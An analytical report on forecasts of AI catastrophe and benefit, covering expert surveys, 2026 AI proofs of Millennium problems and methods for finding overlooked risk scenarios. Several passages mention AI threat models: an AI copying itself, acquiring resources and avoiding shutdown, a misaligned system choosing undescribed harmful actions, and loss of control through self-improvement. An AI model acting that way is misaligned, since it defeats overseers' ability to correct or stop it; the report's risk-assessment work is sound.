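The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk received after GPT-4's release, not to the discussions.

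This project provides some of the best evidence on whether working through detail brings people closer to agreement, and it suggests that doing so mostly does not. But it had no comparison group and deliberately chose people with strongly opposed views. People who have not made up their minds might respond more.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. In one of the study's examples, a person gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance and some other event a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If the event happens, the person's estimate of catastrophe will fall to 6.2 percent, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7 percent. For the person's beliefs to be consistent, the average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current 25 percent, and it does.

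One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 percent. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1 percent, but they gave it about a 1 percent chance.

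Some of the remaining disagreement came from how much each side trusted theory. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on an argument with several steps, while the sceptics generally doubted that such arguments could predict the future and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. A more detailed threat model is unlikely to move sceptics who distrust multi-step arguments.

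The two sides were much closer about the distant future. They estimated the probability that AI would cause at least one of a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Participants considered several separate outcomes, so an unpacking effect may have raised both figures, but even then the sceptics clearly did not think AI was safe. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, so a threat model that stops at 2100 would leave out most of the harm the sceptics expect.

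A survey after the 2022 tournament may be only weak evidence that timing explains much of the disagreement. Superforecasters who answered it had put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.225 percent, and they gave 1 percent for human extinction, with no cause specified, when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1 percent, so the assumption about AGI may have changed their minds very little.

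## The LEAP panel's forecasts of AI harms, benefits and breakthroughs

Everyone in the 2022 tournament had to guess how fast AI would progress when estimating the risk of extinction, so two people could give the same estimate while expecting very different futures. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that can separate judgements about the speed of progress from judgements about risk. The institute sends monthly questions to more than 330 computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It asked about AI's harms in May and June 2026, and about the benefits a few weeks later. For many of the questions, panellists gave one answer assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and another assuming rapid progress.

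### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament.

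| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

LEAP's experts put the risk five times higher for the two later dates, and more than 12 times higher for 2030, if AI progress is rapid. Even so, they are less worried than the AI specialists of 2022, who put the risk by 2100 at 12 percent without assuming rapid progress. Those specialists had volunteered for a long project on existential risk, while LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers.

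An overall probability also requires a view on how likely each kind of progress is. If only these two scenarios were possible, it would be

$$P(\text{catastrophe})=0.10\,r+0.02\,(1-r)$$

where $r$ is the chance of rapid progress. This gives 4 percent if $r$ is 25 percent and 8 percent if $r$ is 75 percent. The format makes a shared cause explicit, which Carlsmith thought a good list of premises should do. Someone who changes their mind about the speed of AI can update the estimate without reconsidering everything else.

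In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before that could happen.

The panel's experts and superforecasters expect smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62 percent chance of a major harm event by 2050, meaning at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. In the tournament, superforecasters were far more doubtful than AI experts about mass death, but their doubts about extreme outcomes evidently don't stop them from expecting serious harm.

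Panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, with military systems next. Fewer named people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Accidents are not among AI developers' most common threat models, so an ordinary mistake in a power grid or water system may get less attention than this panel thinks it deserves.

### Longer lives and faster growth

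The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, from June and July 2026.

| Median expert forecast | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

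Under rapid progress, the median expert also expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent a year over the past two decades, and gave a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent. Sustained growth of 5 percent doubles an economy in about 14 years, while 10 percent does so in about seven. Publishing the one in ten estimate reduces summary loss, because the median alone would not show that experts took such high growth seriously. The median forecast for life expectancy, 95, does not show whether they saw any real chance of people living to 120 or 150.

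Experts expected rapid progress to have less effect on growth in poorer countries. Their median forecast for growth there in 2050 was close to 6 percent, about the rate of the 2000s, and some panellists thought robots would draw manufacturing back to rich countries.

The panel also did not expect people to become much more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI progressed. Some panellists thought the new wealth would not be widely shared, and some feared that AI would leave people without a sense of purpose. A future could therefore be extremely good by the usual measures of health and income even if people reported being only slightly more satisfied.

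### How the two extremes go together

The most favourable answer available in MIT's itemised survey was negligible harm. LEAP avoided this omission with a separate wave on benefits, which made panellists think about good outcomes directly instead of treating them as whatever remained after the harms.

But two sets of medians cannot show how often the extremes occur in the same future. Under rapid progress, experts gave a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 10 percent chance of growth of at least 10 percent in 2050. These forecasts are compatible with very different pictures of the future:

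| How the extremes are related | Both | Exactly one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| They are independent | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| They always occur together | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The last row is possible, since an economy could boom in 2050 and a catastrophe could follow in 2070. If the same AI systems would cause both, a government that slowed AI down to avoid the catastrophe would also give up the boom. If the two depend on different decisions, the government might be able to avoid the catastrophe and keep the boom.

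Comparing each panellist's answers in the two waves would show whether people who expect a boom also tend to expect a catastrophe. To learn whether any of them thinks a boom makes catastrophe more likely, the institute would have to ask them for the probability of a catastrophe if growth had already reached 10 percent.

Reading the waves separately also makes it hard to weigh one extreme against the other. The chance of catastrophe by 2100 is eight percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Since a tenth of humanity is at least 800 million people, that amounts to an expected loss of at least 64 million lives. Rapid progress would also prevent about 1.15 million more deaths a year from the three diseases than slow progress, or roughly 58 million if that gap lasted from 2050 to 2100. The two totals are surprisingly close, though the comparison is very rough because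 it leaves cancer and heart disease out of the benefits and catastrophes far above the threshold out of the harms.

LEAP has also asked a question that covers both good and bad extremes. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by the size of their impact on society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on average gave a 24 percent chance that by 2040 AI will rank as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. They gave another 11 percent to the top level, which Silver reserves for changes as large as the rise of humans. An expert who expects extinction and one who expects the end of disease could both choose that level. On a separate question, 57.5 percent of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years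 to be positive, but their answers don't show which of them were thinking of the top of the scale.

### Amodei's case that people underestimate both extremes

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate both how much good AI could do and how bad its risks could be. He suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, and that human lifespans might double to about 150 years.

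The two halves of this claim support each other if both depend on how powerful AI becomes. Someone who expects AI to remain a capable assistant has little reason to expect either an end to most diseases or a loss of human control. In LEAP's forecasts, the median expert's estimates of both catastrophe and life expectancy likewise rise with faster AI progress. These forecasts are still much less dramatic than Amodei's. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects Americans to live to 95 at the end of the century, compared with Amodei's figure of 150.

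Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will be powerful. Even a powerful technology need not produce extreme results. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, expect institutions to slow both AI's benefits and its harms.

His reason for talking more about risks than benefits was that he thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices could greatly change the risks. On this view, it could be sensible to do less detailed work on good outcomes. That becomes a mistake only if readers take the number of threat models as a sign of how likely the harms are.

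### The error in the progress-scenario question

LEAP's conditional forecasts are of limited use without a probability of rapid progress, and the panel's first attempt to supply one was flawed. In the summer of 2025, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23 percent would choose rapid progress and 28 percent slow progress. The institute mistakenly reported these predicted shares as the probabilities of the scenarios.

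Readers pointed out in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist sees a 25 percent chance that progress will be so obviously fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and a 75 percent chance that nobody does. This panellist's average expected share of votes is 25 percent. A second panellist is certain that progress will be uneven and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. Both could answer 25 percent, although the second sees no chance of unmistakably rapid progress. The first could also answer zero, the most likely share.

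By early December the institute had corrected its report, which now gives the figures as predicted shares of the panel. A researcher at the institute defended the general approach, which lets it reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. But the researcher said the question was never meant to capture extreme possibilities and was a poor guide to them.

Critics also complained about the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load some dishwashers. Panellists who expected AI to stall could choose the slow scenario as the nearest match, but their answers then looked the same as those of panellists who expected all these abilities. Similarly, the rapid scenario covered both the progress it described and anything beyond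 that. Panellists also disagreed about where the scale began, since some thought the slow scenario had already happened.

Summaries can lose detail even when the questions are sound. Another wave covered when AI would overtake superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the institute's online post about that wave left out nuance that was in the full report. Good Judgment supplies some of LEAP's superforecasters and has an interest in how superforecasters compare with AI.

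### A close reading of the Millennium Prize rules

In 2025 LEAP also asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for solving each of these seven problems, and six were still unsolved. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among superforecasters.

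In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains how he reached his own forecasts of 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. He began with the question's wording. AI's contribution counted as help only if five specialists would call it original, important and unlikely to exist without AI. A problem counted as solved only if it met the Clay Mathematics Institute's conditions: a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it.

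The two-year wait almost settled the 2027 question, because somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland enjoyed finding this, since it let him forecast a probability close to zero and expect a good Brier score. He also noted that the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, was published seven years before the institute announced that it had met the conditions.

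For the later dates, Mayland considered how long the problems had lasted. They were about 100 years old on average, and mathematicians had solved one of the seven, which suggested slow progress. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. How far Mayland trusted that remark affected his forecast more than anything else. He then did a pre-mortem, in which he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why, and decided that he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it.

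Working through the detail therefore lowered his 2027 forecast almost to zero and left his 2030 forecast at twice the median. Mayland suspected that the other panellists had given Hassabis's statement less weight or had never seen it. He thought they might also have given the prize rules more weight, and that doing so would be reasonable.

A 20 percent forecast could conceal a much higher opinion of AI's mathematical ability. For the 2030 deadline,

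$$P(\text{counts as solved})=P(\text{published by end of 2028})\times P(\text{accepted in time, if published})$$

If a panellist answered 20 percent and thought a publishable solution had a 50 percent chance of being accepted in time, that answer would imply a 40 percent chance that AI produces such a solution by 2028. On the same assumption, Mayland's 40 percent would imply 80 percent. But a panellist who never read the rules might have meant 20 percent as the chance of a solution by 2030, and the median combines both kinds of answer.

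### The proofs of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents found that a solution of the equations can break down, or "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents were involved and that the proof passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the agents worked for 88 hours and that computing and electricity cost $10 million or more.

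On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code long. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

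AI had therefore solved two of the problems more than four years before the 2030 deadline, but LEAP's question had not resolved. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, welcomed news that the problem had "apparently been settled" and described its own evaluation as deliberately unhurried. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, accepts that Alpöge's proof has been "found and formally verified", but expects that reaching the human understanding required by the prize rules will be arduous. OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize.

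Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day of the announcement, the two-year wait would last until September 2028. Mayland's 2 percent for 2027 was therefore an excellent answer to the question as written, but it would have badly misled anyone who read it as the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2027.

The 2030 question could still resolve as "no" if publication or acceptance takes too long. Someone who forecast 20 percent would then receive a smaller Brier penalty than Mayland, 0.04 against 0.16, even though Mayland's forecast was closer to what AI achieved. A rival human proof could also complicate the question. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. It is more than 900 pages long, and he says it is far from ready.

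Forecasters who had seen the first breakthrough still underestimated the next one. Williams reports that superforecasters in a later LEAP wave gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the central estimate on Metaculus for the Riemann hypothesis was 2035 a few days before Alpöge's announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) cautions in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many Metaculus users do not update their forecasts regularly, so the community's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

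Bettors may then have moved too far in the other direction, perhaps because a dramatic success, like a vivid story, can make the next one feel imminent. Within about a week, the market price of a bet that someone would settle another Millennium problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent had been too low but called the new price an overreaction.

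The proofs affect the panel's estimates of harm and benefit mainly as evidence about the speed of progress. In LEAP's slow scenario for 2030, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, a description that is already out of date in mathematics. Based on the panel's figures, someone who now thinks rapid progress is more likely should raise their estimates of both the chance of catastrophe and the expected gains in health.

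It is much less clear how far to raise them. Häggström fears that AI systems this good at mathematics will soon be good enough at AI research to improve themselves, and that humanity could lose control as a result. Williams takes this possibility seriously but points out that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, in which case a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

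### Time horizons and calibration

Another forecast went out of date before the survey closed. Starting on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked for the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, meaning the length of tasks that an AI completes 80 percent of the time. METR's better-known figures use a looser standard of 50 percent. The record at the 80 percent standard was then 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months.

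On 8 May, three days before the survey ended, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had roughly doubled in under three weeks, and almost eight months of the year were left.

METR's report of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures use the 50 percent standard and a new set of harder tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the panel's 3.4 hours. But if horizons at the 80 percent standard grew equally fast, they would have risen from 3.1 to 3.5 hours in about three weeks, so the panel's forecast for the end of the year was very probably too low. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours at the 80 percent standard by 2030, and the median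 superforecaster by 2028. Both dates now look too late.

A few surprises cannot establish that LEAP's panellists are badly calibrated. Some of the events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 10 percent chance should still happen. If one forecaster gave an event a 40 percent chance and another gave it 20 percent, its happening favours the first forecaster by only two to one. Under the usual statistical standards, it takes about 36 independent questions to distinguish a true probability of 20 percent from one of 40 percent.

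The questions here were not independent either, since the two proofs and the longer time horizons all came from the same wave of AI progress. These were also among the year's most striking results, and choosing forecasts because progress was faster than predicted will make forecasters look too cautious. In the earlier tournament, by contrast, forecasters had overestimated progress in climate technology.

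Studies of calibration need far more data. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but forecasts in some high-stakes areas were systematically biased. A forecaster's good overall record is therefore weak support for their estimate of a 2 or 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe.

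## Finding the scenarios that a threat model leaves out

Even a well-calibrated forecaster can only answer the questions that somebody thinks to ask. Several methods are meant to find scenarios that nobody has listed. Most of the evidence for them comes from fields outside AI, such as nuclear safety and emergency planning.

### Writing catastrophes and pricing them separately

Carpenter and colleagues took the idea for their two-team process, which they call dark speculation, from American terrorism insurance. A government programme sent insurers a scenario in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning and spreads radioactive caesium about ten kilometres to the north-east. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had ever happened, so they had no past claims to consult.

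For AI, an agency would write a similarly specific story of a catastrophe. Underwriters would estimate how likely the catastrophe is in a given period and how much it would cost. The agency would add their figures to the estimates for disasters that have already happened, publish the story and the numbers, and start another. A story can also help identify safeguards if it includes a step at which someone could have prevented the disaster.

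The teams stay separate so that the underwriters can be sceptical. Someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe scenario coherent will probably find it convincing, as the conjunction fallacy suggests. An underwriter who had no part in the writing can more easily give it a probability close to zero. The separation also lets the writers pursue a strange idea without having to defend its probability.

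Carpenter and colleagues also treat each round of writing as independent of the others. Returning to the same kind of catastrophe might save effort, but it could keep the team from taking a fresh approach. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to software that writes test scenarios for AI models. The software has no access to its earlier scenarios, because examples tend to produce minor variations of themselves, and a separate stage checks the results for variety.

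The mathematical model compares this process with an analyst who does no organised speculation. Suppose a catastrophe happens $\lambda$ times a year on average and costs $\xi$ each time, and the analyst has a probability $\pi$ of allowing for it anyway. On average, the analyst's estimate of the yearly loss is too low by

$$(1-\pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

If the catastrophe happens once every 100 years on average and costs $200 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst who has a 25 percent chance of including it will, on average, leave out $1.5 billion of that.

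The formula shows that leaving out real dangers makes an estimate too low, but not that the stories describe real dangers or that the underwriters price them well. Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against the underwriters' own estimates rather than the true risk, and they assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero. In the experiments on doctors, people who judged outcomes one at a time gave each too high a probability. If underwriters did the same, every story would raise the total, even if it added little real risk.

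Carpenter and colleagues consider the possibility that underwriters share the writers' fears. An analyst who skipped the exercise could then be closer to the truth. They report no trial of the process on AI, and they argue that running it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

The writers have their own biases and may favour dramatic events, events that resemble past ones, or subjects they know well. The process is also designed to exclude slow deterioration, so a polycrisis of the kind Bales describes would be hard to fit in. Publishing the stories is risky too, because attackers could learn from them, and a misaligned AI system might choose a harmful action because no human had described it. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private.

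### Putting a number on everything else

However many stories the writers produce, they will fail to imagine some catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues do not estimate this remainder, and warn that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident and underestimate it.

A residual category at least makes the remainder visible. The difficulty is choosing the number, since people in the fault-tree experiments put far too little there, while the AI specialists surveyed in 2021 gave it a quarter of the probability on average. If the listed scenarios have a total probability of $L$, and unlisted ones account for a share $u$ of the whole risk, the whole risk is

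$$\frac{L}{1-u}$$

provided that the scenarios do not overlap. With $L$ at 3 percent, the whole risk is 4 percent if $u$ is a quarter and 6 percent if $u$ is a half.

Analysts could estimate how many scenarios they have missed by adapting a method from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose two teams independently list 40 and 30 scenarios, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is $40\times30/20=60$. Together the teams have found 50 different scenarios, so about ten are missing. However, teams with similar backgrounds will think of the same scenarios, which makes the estimate too low. The method also doesn't show how probable or harmful the missing scenarios are.

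The British government already uses a residual category for disease. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) includes "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. It puts the likelihood of such pandemics at between 5 and 25 percent and rates their impact as catastrophic. Past pandemics provide a rough base rate for this estimate, but there is no base rate for an AI catastrophe that nobody has imagined.

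The category is useful even without a precise number, because stockpiles and emergency teams can help whatever the cause. Similarly, an AI company could practise withdrawing a model quickly without knowing why it might need to.

### Tracing backwards from a harm

A threat model usually runs forwards, from something an AI system can do to the damage that follows. An analyst can also start with the damage and ask what would have to happen first. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses both directions. It adapts a method that industries such as nuclear power and aerospace use to estimate the likelihood and severity of chains of events.

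Working forwards, assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and trace the harms these could lead to. Working backwards, they start from harm to people, society or the natural world and trace its possible causes. For mass manipulation, they might decide that the AI system would need an advanced ability to model human psychology, which in turn requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. If working backwards leads to a cause that the forward analysis didn't start from, the forward analysis has missed that cause.

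Wisakanto and colleagues add a technique that pushes assessors towards the extremes. Assessors take one feature of the system at a time, suppose that it reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also look at pairs of features, since two abilities that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. This takes time, so Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth and accept broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of precise figures.

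The main evidence for the method is its long record in other industries. That record applies only partly to AI, because engineers usually know how the parts of a reactor can fail, whereas an AI system may fail in new ways. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen risks, which amounts to a residual category.

Tracing backwards can also miss scenarios, because it only finds routes to the harms that analysts choose as starting points. Past cases keep the analysis realistic, but they bias it towards familiar kinds of damage. Working backwards can also make a catastrophe look more remote, as in RAND's study of extinction.

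### Combining uncertain factors

Another approach is to list the main uncertainties about the future, give each a few possible values, and consider every combination. The number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten factors with five values each give

$$5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$$

Reading one description a minute without a break, an analyst would need more than 18 years to get through them.

Morphological analysis reduces the number of judgements by checking pairs of values instead of whole scenarios. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each of those has 25 pairs of values, so analysts need 1,125 judgements. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of possible future civilisations, used this method and scored each pair of values from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). The AI model Claude supplied arguments about which values fitted together,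 and the researchers made the final decisions.

Ruling out even a small share of the pairs removes most of the scenarios. If the pairs are excluded at random, the average number of scenarios left is as follows.

| Share of value pairs ruled out | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| None | 9,765,625 |
| 10% | About 85,000 |
| 20% | About 425 |
| 30% | About 1 |

Cross-impact balance analysis, which *Polyscene* (2026) describes alongside morphological analysis, is more demanding. Analysts score how much each value makes the others more or less likely, and a computer keeps only the combinations in which the values support one another. Kilian and colleagues instead used clusters in experts' answers.

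These methods are good at producing combinations that no one would have thought of, but the cuts can remove the futures that analysts are looking for. A single mistaken exclusion in the ten-factor example deletes $5^8$, or 390,625, scenarios. For example, an analyst might wrongly rule out a binding treaty between two intense rivals, even though the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control treaties during the Cold War. Consistency scores mostly reflect how the world works now, so they may exclude both catastrophes and unusually good outcomes that depend on a break with the past.

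Choosing only the most likely scenarios is even more likely to leave out extreme outcomes. *Polyscene* describes an IBM system that searches for chains of events that could explain warning signs and ranks the most probable chains first. A team that stopped after the first few results would see very few extreme outcomes at either end. It could instead keep a varied set of the combinations that pass the consistency check, including some that look improbable.

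### Assuming that the forecast failed

A premortem asks people to assume that a plan or forecast has failed and to explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it for project teams. Each member first lists reasons alone, so that people can record unusual worries before hearing what others think, and the team then combines the lists. Barak's question about how things went wrong by 2030 is a premortem for the arrival of AGI.

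The laboratory evidence is modest. *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that people gave longer explanations, with more specific events, when they treated an outcome as certain than when they treated it as uncertain. It made little difference whether the outcome was in the past or the future. The useful part of a premortem therefore seems to be the instruction to treat failure as certain. But a longer explanation does not necessarily include the right cause.

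Mayland's premortem on the Millennium problems is a more relevant example because it pointed him in the right direction. But one success isn't enough to show that the premortem helped, especially since he gave more weight to Hassabis's remark.

Explaining a failure may also make it seem more likely, for the same reason that unpacking an event does. A team can limit this effect by using the premortem only to find scenarios and asking other people to estimate each scenario's probability, as in dark speculation.

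### Adding benign scenarios

Two of these methods can find benign extremes without much change. A set of combinations will include very good futures if each factor has at least one good value, and a team running a premortem on a forecast can ask why the forecast was too pessimistic. The other methods start from harm, so a team would have to change the instructions.

| Method | How to add benign extremes |
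|---|---|
| Separate writers and underwriters | Commission stories in which AI becomes very capable but the feared harm does not appear, and price those too |
| Residual category | Split it into outcomes worse than those listed and outcomes better than those listed |
| Tracing backwards | Start from a great benefit, or from a decade without the feared harm, and ask what it requires |
| Combining factors | Keep some of the best combinations that survive the consistency check |
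| Premortem | Assume that the forecast was far too pessimistic as well as far too optimistic |

Suppose a company's threat model describes criminals who use its AI system to attack hospitals. The company could require a second scenario in which the same system goes on sale and attacks on hospitals do not increase. The writers would have to explain why. For example, hospitals might have used AI to repair their software first. If that explanation were plausible, it would also suggest a step the company could take.

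The second scenario needs a probability too, or it will only appear to balance the first. Experts should divide 100 percent among the attack, the harmless outcome and everything else, because they would probably overestimate all three if asked about each separately.

The UN's *Foresight Scenario Building Methodology* ensures that some scenarios are positive by fixing four types in advance: breakdown, status quo, progress and breakthrough. But its scenarios start from the risks that a survey found to be most connected. Even in the breakthrough scenario, countries work together to overcome a global cybersecurity incident. This covers a disaster that people handle well, but not a feared disaster that never happens or a very large benefit. A team that wants both of these benign extremes has to request each one explicitly.

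### The European and British rules

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, commits companies that sign it to identifying the systemic risks from an AI model, developing scenarios for each, and then modeling and estimating the risk. They will often need at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can show conclusively that the risk is absent. This makes it hard to dismiss a risk once it has been identified, but does not help much with risks that companies fail to identify. Jackson and colleagues point out that no objective test shows whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where the categories of attack are well established.

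The EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies follow, also affects which scenarios they look for. Its definition of systemic risk, quoted by the consultancy Emergo by UL, refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". The definition sets no upper limit on the severity of harms, but it gives companies little reason to look for harms that are hard to foresee and no reason to look for benefits.

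The British government's National Risk Register describes each risk through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which its 2026 guide defines as the worst plausible version once planners have excluded "highly unlikely extremes". This limits how severe each scenario can be, but the register can still include rare events, and its lowest likelihood band is below 0.2 percent. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses the same approach and stresses that these scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen.

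The 2026 guide lists AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the country. The government assesses chronic risks by a separate method. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk. That category suits slow changes in work or politics, but a sudden loss of control would be an emergency.

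A cut-off has practical advantages. Without one, writers could make almost any risk end in the collapse of society by adding enough bad luck, and planners could no longer rank floods against power cuts. A common rule also stops one department from submitting a moderate scenario while another submits the worst it can imagine. Preparations also have to be feasible, and a hospital can plan for half its staff being ill but can do very little to prepare for human extinction.

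Against this, the excluded extremes may contain much of the expected harm, as the single disastrous year did in the earlier insurance example. They also add up. The register has 87 standalone risks. If each had an excluded extreme with a 0.1 percent chance of happening over the same period, and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.999^{87}\approx0.083$$

or about one in 12. Planners also have to judge which extremes are implausible, and people are often wrong about events they have never seen.

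The COVID-19 pandemic exposed a different problem, reliance on a single scenario. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service organisations, the official inquiry found that Britain had relied too much on plans for pandemic influenza. The plans also concentrated on coping with a disease instead of stopping its spread, and did not adequately consider how one risk could set off others. A more severe influenza scenario would not have corrected any of these faults.

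A severe scenario can also distract people from ordinary outcomes. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports evidence from Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service. He thought the government had been slow to act early in the outbreak because it focused on how likely the reasonable worst case was and gave too little thought to what would probably happen. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended using a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single worst case.

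Excluding the most extreme scenarios is reasonable when a planner is deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, since those beds will also help in a milder emergency. It is much less suitable for deciding whether to release an AI system that might cause permanent harm, because prevention is then the only useful preparation and the excluded extreme may be the main reason to delay. A government could plan around a single scenario and still record the worst version it excluded, with a rough probability and the reason for leaving it out.

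## Estimating the probability and size of extreme outcomes

After listing an extreme outcome, analysts still have to estimate how likely it is and how bad it would be. They take these estimates from models and experts, and either can be wrong by far more than the stated range implies.

### The chance that the model is wrong

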